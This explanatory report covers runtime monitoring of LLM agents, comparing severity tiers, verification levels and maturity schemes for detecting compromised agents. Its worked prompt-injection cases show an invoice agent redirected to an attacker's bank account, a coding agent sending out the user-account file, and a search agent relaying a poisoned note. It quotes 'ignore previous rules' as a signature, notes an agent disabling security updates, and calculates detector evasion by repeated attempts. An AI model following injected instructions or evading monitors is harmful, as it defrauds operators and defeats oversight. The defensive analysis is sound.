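# Runtime monitoring of LLM agents: security tiers, validation and the evidence on behavioural anomaly detection

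## Agents, compromises and the case for anomaly detection

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, usually over many steps. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and give them the passwords and permissions the work requires. Anyone who gains influence over an agent can then use those permissions. To manage this risk, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend continuous monitoring, among other practices, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

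Behavioural anomaly detection is one way to monitor an agent. The operator builds a model of the agent's normal behaviour, or baseline, and software raises an alarm when the agent departs from it. This is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what an attack looks like. To assess whether the method detects agents that outsiders have actually taken over, one needs to know what an agent does, what records it leaves and what "taken over" means.

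### What an agent does in a session

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture that typical agents share: a language model for reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. Engineers often call the software around the model the harness. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with text or a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. A session is one run of the agent on one task.

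The running example is an agent that pays invoices. It has three tools, for reading emails from suppliers, looking up purchase orders and submitting payments. In an ordinary session, it opens an email containing an invoice, finds the matching order, checks that the amounts agree and submits a payment to the supplier's bank account.

Each use of a tool is a tool call. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, defines a call as a tool's name and a set of arguments, to which the server responds with a result. For the payment tool, the arguments might be a supplier, an amount and an account number. The protocol does not link one call to the next. Earlier versions let a server issue a session identifier that later requests had to carry, but the July 2026 release removed it, as the Agentic AI Foundation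 explains in its notes on the changes. Working out which calls belonged to one session therefore requires information from another source, such as the agent's own software.

### What a trace records

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps in a session. How much it contains depends on the settings. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has drafted conventions for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify that the record of an agent's run should include, where available, the agent's name and version, the model, an identifier for the conversation, and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover individual tool calls, recommend recording the tool's name but make its arguments and result opt-in. Instructions and messages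 are also opt-in, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information.

On default settings, the invoice agent's trace would list three tool names in order. It would not include the account number that received the money, because that number is an argument of the last call and arguments are recorded only if someone turns that setting on.

### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can inspect tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, work inside the harness, watch the host machine's operating system, or review the trace after the session has ended. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the positions from which a control can act during a session. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a shell command, a direct network connection or a scheduled job, and identifies which paths a control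 in each position can check.

A gateway receives tool calls in full, with their names and arguments, but only those that pass through it. In its basic form, in front of remote tool servers, it covers one of the 15 paths. Routing local tool servers through it as well raises that to three. The harness's own permission checks cover five and can use the session's context. Monitoring at the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network, covers 13. But a monitor there receives only low-level events (this process opened that file, that process contacted this address), without tool names or session identifiers, and mixed with the activity of unrelated programs.

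These numbers come from an analysis of designs, and results in practice can fall well short of them. Toyoda and colleagues tested four of the 15 paths in working deployments. The one kernel-level product they ran missed eight of 15 test actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some types of kernel events.

Zheng and colleagues call the problem a semantic gap. Application logs record what the agent set out to do, system logs record what happened on the machine, and neither connects the two. Their tool, AgentSight, intercepts decrypted traffic between the agent and the model, collects kernel events, and matches the two by process ancestry, timing and shared content such as file names. In one trial, they told a coding agent to build a program whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the machine's file of user accounts and sent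 it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model, given those 37, flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated task. The trial shows that the approach can work, but it covered only one attack and gave no figure for false alarms, so the approach's reliability is still unknown.

A monitor that reads the finished trace can use the whole session, but by then the invoice agent's payment has been sent. To stop the payment, a monitor must check the call while it is still pending, and having a language model examine every pending call is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes a compromise in which fixed rules select certain pending actions, and a language model examines only those and can block them.

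### What counts as a compromise

An agent is compromised when an outsider has gained influence over what it does or over the credentials it uses. Agents also misbehave without being compromised. An agent may malfunction. In another of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a research agent called a web search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error, and kept repeating the failing call. An agent's own user may misuse it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the scenario of a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The model may also do harm in pursuit of its task with no attacker involved. In the directorate's hypothetical example, an agent that must maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

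The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes between attacks on models through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. It does not cover the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Under the definition above, a backdoor that an outsider planted is a compromise even while dormant.

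These distinctions concern the causes of behaviour, but a monitor works from the behaviour itself. A deleted firewall log may look the same in a trace whether an attacker, an insider or a malfunctioning model deleted it, and an operator would probably want an alarm in each case. But in a test of how well a monitor detects compromises, an alarm about a malfunction counts as a false alarm.

Outsiders can compromise an agent in several ways. The most studied is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, give the example of an email search that returns a message with an order to delete a project folder. Attackers can also poison a tool, by taking over the server behind it or by writing a misleading description that leads agents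 to choose it. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that tampering with an agent's stored memory can gradually corrupt its reasoning. An attacker who steals the agent's keys can act under its identity without influencing the model. Malicious software packages can carry an attacker's code into the agent or its host when someone installs them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, highlights behaviour hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse in its list of the ten main risks to agent applications. Research covers the risks less evenly. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt with attacks on what agents take in, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with the actions agents take, such as the misuse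 of tools.

The attack on the invoice agent is a prompt injection. An email that appears to come from a supplier contains an instruction to pay into a different bank account, and the agent follows it. It calls the same tools as always in the same sequence, reading the email, looking up the order and submitting the payment. The amount matches the order, and the only change is the bank account, which is one argument of the payment call. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, also hypothetical, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow. The attacker inherits the agent's broad permissions, alters contracts and approves payments without setting off any alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

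### Anomalies, signatures, rules and classifiers

Anomaly detection is one of several ways to decide whether a session should raise an alarm. It needs a baseline, drawn from past sessions or a specification, but no examples of attacks. One check that Zhang and colleagues recommend is of this type. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far a new input lies from the cluster of past harmless queries.

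Signature detection raises an alarm when behaviour matches a known attack pattern. For LLM agents, it typically searches for phrases like "ignore previous rules", or for punctuation that imitates the end of a document so that the model will take the next line as a new instruction. A fixed policy rule defines what the agent may do, regardless of which attacks have been seen before. For example, a rule might prohibit a paragraph of text in a field meant for a yes or a no. A developer trains a supervised classifier on sessions labelled as benign or attacked, so the classifier depends on those examples just as signature detection depends on known patterns.

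A signature would catch the altered invoice if the attacker used familiar wording, but it might miss new wording. A rule allowing payments only to accounts in an approved register would block the transfer, provided someone had written the rule and kept the register accurate. A classifier's chance of detecting the attack would depend on how closely it resembled the attacks in the classifier's training data. An anomaly detector would need a baseline that included the accounts each supplier normally uses.

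These approaches overlap. A baseline built from a specification is close to a set of policy rules, and a language model that reads traces can look for known attacks, rule violations or unusual behaviour, depending on its instructions. Unlike the other approaches, anomaly detection needs a record that persists across sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that agent frameworks did not yet provide one.

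### How to measure a detector

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 sessions, 20 of which an attacker has compromised. The counts below are invented.

| | Attacked sessions | Benign sessions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This monitor flags only one benign session in twenty, yet about three in four of its alarms are false because benign sessions outnumber attacked ones 49 to 1. If attacks became rarer and the detector stayed the same, precision would fall, but recall and the false positive rate would not change.

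Many detectors give each session a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the number of false positives. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attacked session above a random benign one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign sessions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in five of the six attacked-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

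### Four premises

The general argument for monitoring assumes that some attacks will succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that no complex software is free of defects and that better models will not make agents immune, so organisations should treat compromise as a normal operating condition and prepare to detect it, as security teams already do for ordinary computers. This supports monitoring in general, but anomaly detection also requires that a compromise cause a visible departure from normal behaviour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says only that a compromised agent may make unusual sequences of tool calls, or send suspicious messages to other agents, while its routine output remains plausible. Its example is an agent that retrieves a poisoned document, answers the user's question correctly, and runs hidden commands in the background.

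Spelled out, the case for anomaly detection has four premises.

1. A compromised agent behaves differently from an uncompromised one. For the invoice agent, the difference is a payment to another account.
2. The difference appears in what the monitor records. The invoice agent's trace would have to include the account number, or something else that changed along with it.
3. The difference is larger than ordinary variation. Suppliers do change banks for honest reasons, and the attack would have to stand out from those changes.
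4. Alarms come early enough, and are rare enough, to act on. Someone, or some automatic control, would have to respond before the money was beyond recovery, and staff would need to be still taking the monitor's alarms seriously.

The argument depends on all four, because the altered invoice can get through if any one fails. The following sections test them against controlled experiments, the arithmetic of alarms and how people discovered real compromises.

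## Severity tiers and verification levels

Most security standards rank systems by the harm a failure could cause and require more controls at higher ranks. Whether the invoice agent's operator has to run anomaly detection therefore depends on the agent's rank.

### Three meanings of severity

An agent's severity is the harm that would follow if an attacker took it over, and severity tiers rank agents by that harm. Severity depends on the agent's permissions and data, and it stays the same from one session to the next. The invoice agent can send money to strangers, while a search agent that only reads public web pages and returns summaries can do much less damage by itself.

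Threat severity is how serious a particular flaw or method of attack is. OWASP has drafted a severity scoring system, AIVSS, that covers risks including tool misuse and failures that cascade from one agent to another. Version 0.8 starts with CVSS, the usual scale for rating software flaws, adds a risk score for agents, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor, and places the result in a severity band. Engineers can use such scores to decide which flaw to fix first.

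An alarm's severity is how quickly someone has to respond to it. AWS advises operators to route each anomaly to the right response workflow. It counts unexpected tool use, odd reasoning and falling performance as anomalies, and these are not all equally urgent.

The three can differ. A flaw with a very high threat score may be in an agent that has nothing worth stealing. The invoice agent ranks high for potential harm, but it may raise dozens of alarms about suppliers that have only changed their letterhead.

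Only the severity of the agent determines which controls an operator should install before anything has gone wrong. In some standards it does so through a verification level, which ranks security requirements by how demanding they are. The operator judges the possible harm, picks a level to match, and then has to meet the requirements up to that level. (A maturity tier is different again, because it ranks how developed an organisation's routines are.)

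### The three levels of AISVS

The most detailed scheme of this type for AI is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which reached version 1.0 in 2026. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where operators expect sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

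OWASP leaves the method for assessing risk to other frameworks, so two companies could put the same agent at different levels without either breaking a rule. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, written for the assurance firm LRQA, Beard suggests Level 2 as the default for production systems and Level 3 where business impact, regulation or pressure from attackers justifies it.

Two chapters are relevant to monitoring agents. Chapter 12 covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection, and chapter 9 covers agents and the software that coordinates them. OWASP's pre-release drafts of these chapters show how it graded the requirements. The drafts are *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, which later became chapter 12, and *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*. The table lists the draft requirements that matter most for the invoice agent.

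| Draft level | Detection and alarms | Limits on what agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signatures of known jailbreaks and prompt injections | Human approval before payments and other irreversible actions; rules on which tools and argument values an agent may use |
| 2 | Unusual conversation patterns, excessive retries and systematic probing; real-time alerts to security staff | Approval requests that show every detail; audit records that include tool arguments; checks on output passed to other agents |
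| 3 | Deviations in an agent's behaviour that may indicate compromise; automatic isolation of compromised models | Automatic throttling or shutdown when groups of agents behave abnormally; revocation of credentials on suspected compromise |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The Level 3 requirement on compromise applies to "proactive" agents, which act on their own initiative. An agent that starts running when an email arrives probably qualifies, though a vendor could argue otherwise.

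OWASP kept revising both chapters before the release, so these levels are only a guide to those in 1.0. The draft section on detecting abuse had ten requirements at first and eight by June 2026. That month Rico Komenda, one of the project's leaders, moved 12 logging requirements from across the standard into the monitoring chapter (*feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, 2026). The same change moved the fifth requirement on proactive agents to eighth place. The fifth requirement in the earlier draft was about compromised agents, so it probably survived, but Komenda's summary doesn't include its wording or level.

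The number C9.4.3 belonged to a rule about tamper-evident audit logs in the draft, but in 1.0 it belongs to a rule that an agent's credentials rotate on a defined schedule. The draft had a similar credentials rule at Level 3, which also called for rotation at signs of compromise and for rapid revocation. C9.4.3 in 1.0 does not mention either. Anyone who cites a level in a contract or an audit should take it from the released text.

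### The altered invoice at each level

The drafts are specific enough to follow the attack on the invoice agent through them, level by level.

At Level 1, signature detection would catch the malicious email only if its wording matched a known attack. But the draft also requires that financial transfers be blocked until a person approves them, and that rules limit the argument values an agent may supply. One such rule could allow transfers only to accounts on an approved register, which would stop the transfer even if no detector had raised an alert.

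Level 2 makes the approval more useful by requiring the request to show the full recipient and amount, and by tying the approval cryptographically to those details so that nobody can alter the payment afterwards. Without the full details, a clerk might see only the supplier's name and a sum that matches the order. Even with the account number on screen, the clerk still has to compare it with the one on file. Level 2's anomaly detection would contribute little, because it is designed to catch repeated retries and probing, and this attack consists of one email followed by three ordinary tool calls.

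Only Level 3 of the draft requires a detector that looks for signs of a compromised agent. If a company runs the invoice agent at Level 2, as OWASP's general advice would allow, the draft does not require the type of monitoring whose justification depends on the four premises.

There are sensible reasons for this order. Signatures are easy to set up, and a tester can check them with a list of known attacks. A baseline of each agent's behaviour takes longer to build and maintain. An approval gate can also stop a payment, while a detector may only report it. However, OWASP reserves Level 3 for defence against sophisticated attacks, and altering an invoice requires no sophistication. Version 4 of the parent standard, for ordinary web applications, was stricter. It put monitoring for unusual business activity at Level 2, and its examples were actions out of order and actions that a normal user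 would never attempt. That rule might not catch the altered invoice either, since the agent's actions are in the right order and suppliers do sometimes change banks.

The drafts also affect what data a monitor has. At Level 1, the monitoring chapter requires a record of each interaction's metadata, such as the user, session, model version and token count, and excludes the text of prompts and responses by default. At Level 2, it allows the full text in the log only after a security event, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis. The draft agent chapter requires audit records with tool arguments at Level 2. An operator who followed both chapters would have the account number in the log, but not the email that caused the change, unless another detector had already flagged the session.

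This protects privacy but somewhat weakens anomaly detection. Text from few ordinary sessions would be stored, so an operator would have little data for learning what normal text looks like. The operator could still build a baseline of past account numbers, which appear in the tool arguments.

### NIST's baselines and the missing agent overlays

NIST ranks whole information systems by impact. A system is low-impact if its failure would have a limited adverse effect, moderate-impact if the effect would be serious, and high-impact if it would be severe or catastrophic. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, comes with a baseline for each rank. Agencies rate the potential loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline.

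Integrity is likely to determine the invoice agent's rank, because the danger is a false payment. It would rank as moderate or high, depending on how much money it can move. The search agent would rank as low if it reads only public pages. If it could search personnel files, confidentiality would raise its rank, because an agent with read-only access can still leak records even though it cannot change them.

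One control in the catalogue, AC-2(12), comes close to anomaly detection for agents. It requires an organisation to monitor accounts for atypical use, as the organisation defines it, and to report it. Cloudaware's *AC-2(12) Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage (M)(H)* indicates that FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, applies the control at moderate and high impact. The invoice agent would fall under it. But a monitor that tracks only when an account is active, where it connects from and which services it uses would not flag the altered invoice. To catch the attack, the operator would have to include payments to unfamiliar bank accounts in the definition of atypical use.

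NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, published by NIST, defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. Of the five proposed overlays, one covers single agents and another covers multi-agent systems. An overlay could define atypical use for an agent, which the general control leaves undefined.

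Neither agent overlay had appeared by late October 2026. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025 and, according to Digital Health Insights, expected to release a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers models that forecast or classify. That was still the only outline on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, when the agency updated the page on 20 October. The page lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The project, formerly called "COSAiS", was renamed after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but its list of use cases is largely unchanged.

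RAND, an American research institute, has tables that match controls for AI systems to known risks. Control II.AD-1 calls for automated anomaly detection that blocks potentially malicious traffic in both directions. Its stated purpose is to catch unusual patterns that may indicate resource abuse, unauthorised access or inputs designed to manipulate a model. This could help protect the search agent, because if an attacker got it to send private files to an unknown server, the outgoing traffic might well look unusual. The invoice agent's payment would probably be harder to detect, because it is a single request to the company's usual bank and differs from legitimate traffic in only one field.

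RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* also covers agents' actions directly. It treats monitoring as a way to find patterns of misuse and near misses, and lists gradual degradation from model drift as one of the difficulties. Drift matters here because a detector has to tell slow, innocent change from the effects of an attack. At Level 3, OWASP's draft monitoring chapter likewise requires operators to separate sudden, unexplained shifts in behaviour from gradual, expected ones, and to have a route for escalating the sudden ones.

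### Requirements without detection rates

None of these anomaly detection requirements, including AC-2(12) and II.AD-1, sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. The draft AISVS requirement on compromised agents calls for a detector that identifies deviations, but does not specify what share of compromises it must catch or how many innocent sessions it may flag.

The omission matters more in AISVS because OWASP says, in a pre-release preface, that an assessor should be able to confirm each requirement objectively through testing, inspection or audit. These three methods provide very different amounts of evidence. If the invoice agent's operator installed a detector that flags unusually long sessions, an inspector could confirm that it exists, has a baseline and raises alarms when behaviour departs from that baseline. The detector would still miss the altered invoice, because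 that session is of ordinary length.

Automated compliance checks can make the gap wider. Cloudaware, which sells software for managing cloud accounts, lists three automated policies under the control on atypical use. They check whether a customer has enabled Amazon's threat detection service in every region, a tool that analyses access permissions, and one type of logging. These checks are reasonable, but they don't prove that the control works, because a customer could pass all three without anyone having tested whether the monitoring detects a misused account.

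A standard could not easily set one false positive rate or recall requirement for all operators. A false positive rate of 5% means two or three false alarms for an agent with 50 harmless sessions a day, and 2,500 for an agent with 50,000. Recall also depends on the attacks in the test, so a standard that required 90% recall would have to specify the attacks too, and operators might then tune their detectors to those attacks alone.

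A standard could avoid this by requiring each operator to set its own limits, test the detector against them and record the results. OWASP's draft already contains most of what this would need. Level 1 requires operators to track the accuracy, precision and recall of their AI models and compare them with baseline thresholds, and Level 2 requires documented, version-controlled performance baselines. These rules are in a section on declining model performance, so they apply to the monitored model, and nothing in the draft extends them to the detector.

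### A low-severity agent that can instruct a high-severity one

So far each agent has had its own rank. Suppose the company now connects them, so that the search agent looks up suppliers on the web and sends the invoice agent a short note about each one. An attacker plants a hidden instruction on a web page. The search agent reads it and writes a note saying that a supplier has a new bank account. The invoice agent then changes its next payment to go to that account.

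The search agent belongs at Level 1 if it is assessed by its own permissions. Its operator would need to run signature detection, but not monitoring for unusual behaviour. Yet whoever controls the search agent can now influence payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical procurement case works in the same way.

The draft agent chapter has several requirements for communication between agents, and the note would meet most of them. Level 1 requires agents to authenticate each other, and the note does come from the search agent. Messages must also follow a fixed format, which the note does. Level 2 adds checks on meaning, such as whether values fall within a plausible range and are logically consistent. The attacker's real account number would pass these checks.

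Another Level 2 rule covers delegated authority. When one agent acts on behalf of another party, both must have permission for the action. The rule would block a payment request from the search agent, which has no authority to pay anyone. But the search agent only supplied a fact. The company's own accounts process requested the payment, and both parties to that request have permission. The rule therefore does not stop the attack, which changes the information the request relies on.

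Stricter isolation would stop the note only by breaking the connection the company wanted. At Level 1, the draft requires systems to block calls between agents in different security domains by default, and the company could have put its two agents in different domains. At Level 3, each agent must have a context window (the text its model can read at one time) that other agents cannot influence. Read literally, that requirement rules out the note.

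One remedy is to rank an agent by the most harmful action its output can cause. The search agent would then take the invoice agent's rank. NIST's method can lead to the same result because it ranks systems, so if the company treats the two agents as one system, the higher impact applies to both. But companies connect their agents to one another, so a rule like this could put nearly all of them in the top tier, and the ranking would no longer help anyone decide where to spend money.

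The alternative is to leave the search agent's rank low and treat everything it writes as untrusted. That works only if something other than the invoice agent's model checks the note, because the attack relies on that model accepting what it reads. The check could be a register of approved accounts that neither agent can edit, or a phone call to the supplier on a number already in the company's files. The most workable rule probably combines the two approaches by giving each agent the rank of the worst action it can cause without an independent check. Under that rule, the search agent can stay at Level 1 for payments if the register is in place, but otherwise needs the same monitoring as the invoice agent.

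Monitoring the two agents separately might still not be enough. The search agent's trace contains a web page and a note about a supplier, which is normal for it. The invoice agent's trace contains a note from a trusted agent and a matching payment. A monitor would have to join the two traces to connect the payment with the web page where the new account number first appeared.

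## Maturity tiers for agent monitoring

Maturity is how far an organisation has built the controls and routines for monitoring its agents, and a maturity tier is a ranked level of that progress. For example, a company that wants to join the traces of its search agent and its invoice agent needs an identifier that both agents record, a place to keep the records and someone to read them.

Suppose two companies run identical invoice agents. The severity is the same at both, because a thief could take the same sums from either. The second company is more mature because its analysts investigate alarms at night, while the first keeps logs that nobody opens. Buying a monitor and hiring people to use it would make the first company more mature without changing the severity. It could lower the severity by removing the agent's power to submit payments, but this wouldn't affect its maturity.

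Severity determines how much monitoring an agent needs, and maturity determines how much the company can already do, so an operator needs to know both. Two maturity schemes for agents appeared in mid-2026, and both mix maturity with severity to some extent.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announces a guide for companies that deploy agents. Under zero trust, systems check the identity and permissions behind every request, even those from inside the company's own network, and engineers assume that an attacker has already broken in. The guide's controls fall into three tiers "mapped to organizational maturity and risk tolerance". Risk tolerance concerns how much loss a company can bear, so the tiers reflect the severity of potential losses as well as maturity.

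The tiers' names differ between sources. The announcement and Varonis' *Zero Trust for AI Agents* use Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Two other software vendors' summaries of the guide, Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents*, use Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium also quotes a prediction from the guide that the Advanced tier will "become Enterprise standard". That fits only the second set of names, so the guide itself probably uses them. This is hard for most readers to check because, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki, the free PDF is an eight-page excerpt that ends before the tier tables. A contract that asks for "Advanced" monitoring could mean the middle tier in the first set or the top tier in the second.

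Pomerium considers the Foundation tier enough only for small teams and early deployments. It recommends that most organisations aim for Enterprise, which suits companies where one compromise would do real damage to the business. Advanced is for regulated industries, national security and other settings where a breach would have severe consequences.

Monitoring and response is one of the guide's seven areas of control. At the Foundation tier, operators set fixed thresholds, and software does the initial sorting of alarms. For the invoice agent, the thresholds might be a payment above $20,000 or more than 50 payments in a day. The altered invoice would cross neither, because its amount matches the order and it is only one payment.

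At the Enterprise tier, the monitor learns a baseline from past activity. *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook* (Black & White Path) describes this as statistical anomaly detection with adjustable sensitivity. If a supplier usually bills between $2,000 and $3,000, the monitor can flag a $9,000 invoice, even though that is well below the fixed threshold. It would flag a new bank account only if its baseline included account numbers.

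Companies at the Advanced tier add machine-learning analysis that takes context into account. It could consider a change of account together with the email that requested it and the supplier's history. These companies also connect their alarms to SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs prepared sequences of actions called playbooks. A playbook for the invoice agent might hold the payment, revoke the agent's bank credentials and open an investigation.

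Anomaly detection in the usual sense therefore begins in the middle tier of Anthropic's scheme, whereas OWASP's AISVS draft reserved the detection of compromised agents for its top level. A company aiming for the middle of both schemes would need a learned baseline only for Anthropic's.

Tracing has its own tiers, separate from detection. Pomerium lists logs with request identifiers at Foundation, tamper-proof records and tracing across several agents at Enterprise, and a complete history that investigators can replay at Advanced. A company needs Enterprise tracing to connect an altered payment with the web page where the search agent found the new account number. But it can buy an Advanced detector while its records are still at Foundation. If those records contain only the names of tools, the detector has no account numbers to analyse, and the second premise fails however good the machine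 learning is.

Pomerium reports that Anthropic also expects the requirements for each tier to rise, with today's Advanced controls becoming the Enterprise standard and today's Enterprise controls becoming the Foundation standard. A company could therefore drop a tier without changing its controls, so a claim to have reached Enterprise means little without a date.

### Impossible or merely tedious

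Anthropic's guide recommends asking of any control whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious, an idea that already appears in its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026). Rate limits, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message all work by adding friction, and Anthropic expects them to be much less effective against attackers who can use AI to get through tedious steps. It prefers credentials tied to particular hardware, tokens that expire and network paths that do not exist. According to Sprinto, friction alone no longer qualifies even for the Foundation tier, because making 10,000 attempts takes an attacker with AI little more effort than making ten.

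A register of approved accounts passes the test if the payment system enforces it and the agent cannot edit it. However many emails the attacker sends, the agent cannot pay an account outside the register. An instruction telling the agent to be careful about changed bank details would fail, because a more persuasive email might still convince the agent to pay.

Every detector also fails on a literal reading, since some attacks raise no alarm, and repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts against a detector with recall *r*, and each attempt has probability *r* of raising an alarm, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With a recall of 80%, that chance is 20% for one attempt and 89% for ten. With a recall of 99%, it is still 63% for 100 attempts.

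These figures assume that an alarm stops only the attempt that caused it. If the first alarm ends the whole campaign, the attacker has to succeed on the first try, and the chance of that is 20% at a recall of 80%, or 1% at a recall of 99%, however many attempts the attacker could otherwise make. The scope of the response can therefore matter as much as recall. For example, freezing the supplier's bank details until someone has phoned the supplier would protect them however many emails the attacker sends, while blocking the sender's address would achieve little because the attacker can write from another one.

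Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds wording that the detector misses can reuse it. Still, the calculation suggests a reasonable role for detection under Anthropic's test. A hard barrier comes first where one is possible, and a detector covers what the barrier leaves open. The detector works much better when an alarm triggers a response that keeps the attacker from simply trying again.

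Some controls are difficult to classify as either hard barriers or friction. Anthropic lists rate limits as friction, but Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to OWASP's agentic security initiative, lists them among the hard boundaries that an agent cannot override. Both can be right, because the classifications refer to different kinds of limit. A limit on login attempts only slows an attacker down, while a cap on the invoice agent's daily payments limits the loss from a compromise, although one altered invoice could fit under it.

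*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a longtime writer on zero trust, endorses the test but questions the assumption that attackers have unlimited patience. Running AI models costs money, and the essay's author regularly hits usage limits when experimenting with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The objection is fair for attacks that take thousands of attempts and gain little from each. It matters less for the invoice agent, where one email might be enough and success could bring in thousands of dollars.

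### OWASP's adoption model

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, first published on 3 June 2026, is a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers. Its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model compares the kind of agent an organisation has deployed with how well the organisation governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) covers its launch by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, one of the report's leaders.

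The model has six types of deployment, numbered AT0 to AT5. AT0 is shadow AI, meaning tools that staff adopt without the organisation's knowledge or approval. AT1 is an assistant that a vendor builds into its own product and fully controls. AT2 is an AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code. At AT3, staff build agents that act on real data, using a platform that requires little or no programming. An AT4 agent writes and runs code with access to a computer or cloud account. At AT5, the organisation builds the agent itself and controls its identity, tools and limits.

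The other dimension has four levels of governance, which are separate from the three levels of AISVS.

| Governance level | Policies and responsibility | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No recognition that agents bring risks of their own | Minimal logging |
| 1 | Pilot projects under general AI policies, with no defined limits on autonomy | Occasional attack exercises, but no continuous monitoring |
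| 2 | Formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions | Established logging, with periodic monitoring |
| 3 | Workflows tiered by risk, and policies that software enforces | Real-time dashboards for drift and anomalies, and switches that pause agents |

Each combination of type and level is a cell in a matrix. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, the security and governance teams may not see everything the agents do, and in red cells, governance is inadequate. Fogel advised staying out of the red cells. An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce its agents' permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

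Three combinations illustrate the comparison. A company that uses only a vendor's built-in assistant (AT1) and has formal policies, a named owner and regular log reviews (Level 2) has governance designed for roughly this kind of tool. If the same company builds its own agent (AT5) and pilots it with no limits on autonomy (Level 1), it has the mismatch Fogel described at the launch, in which governance made for AI assistants is applied to custom agents. If it runs that agent at Level 3 instead, it can see anomalies as they happen and pause the agent, which is close to the live baselines and real-time containment that Fogel recommends.

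A company cannot set limits for shadow AI, meaning agents it does not know about. Clinton (2026) argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that security leaders who refuse requests to use agents cause this kind of adoption, which leaves them with no monitoring data. Clinton is deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which sells agents, but the argument does not depend on that, since a baseline cannot include unrecorded sessions.

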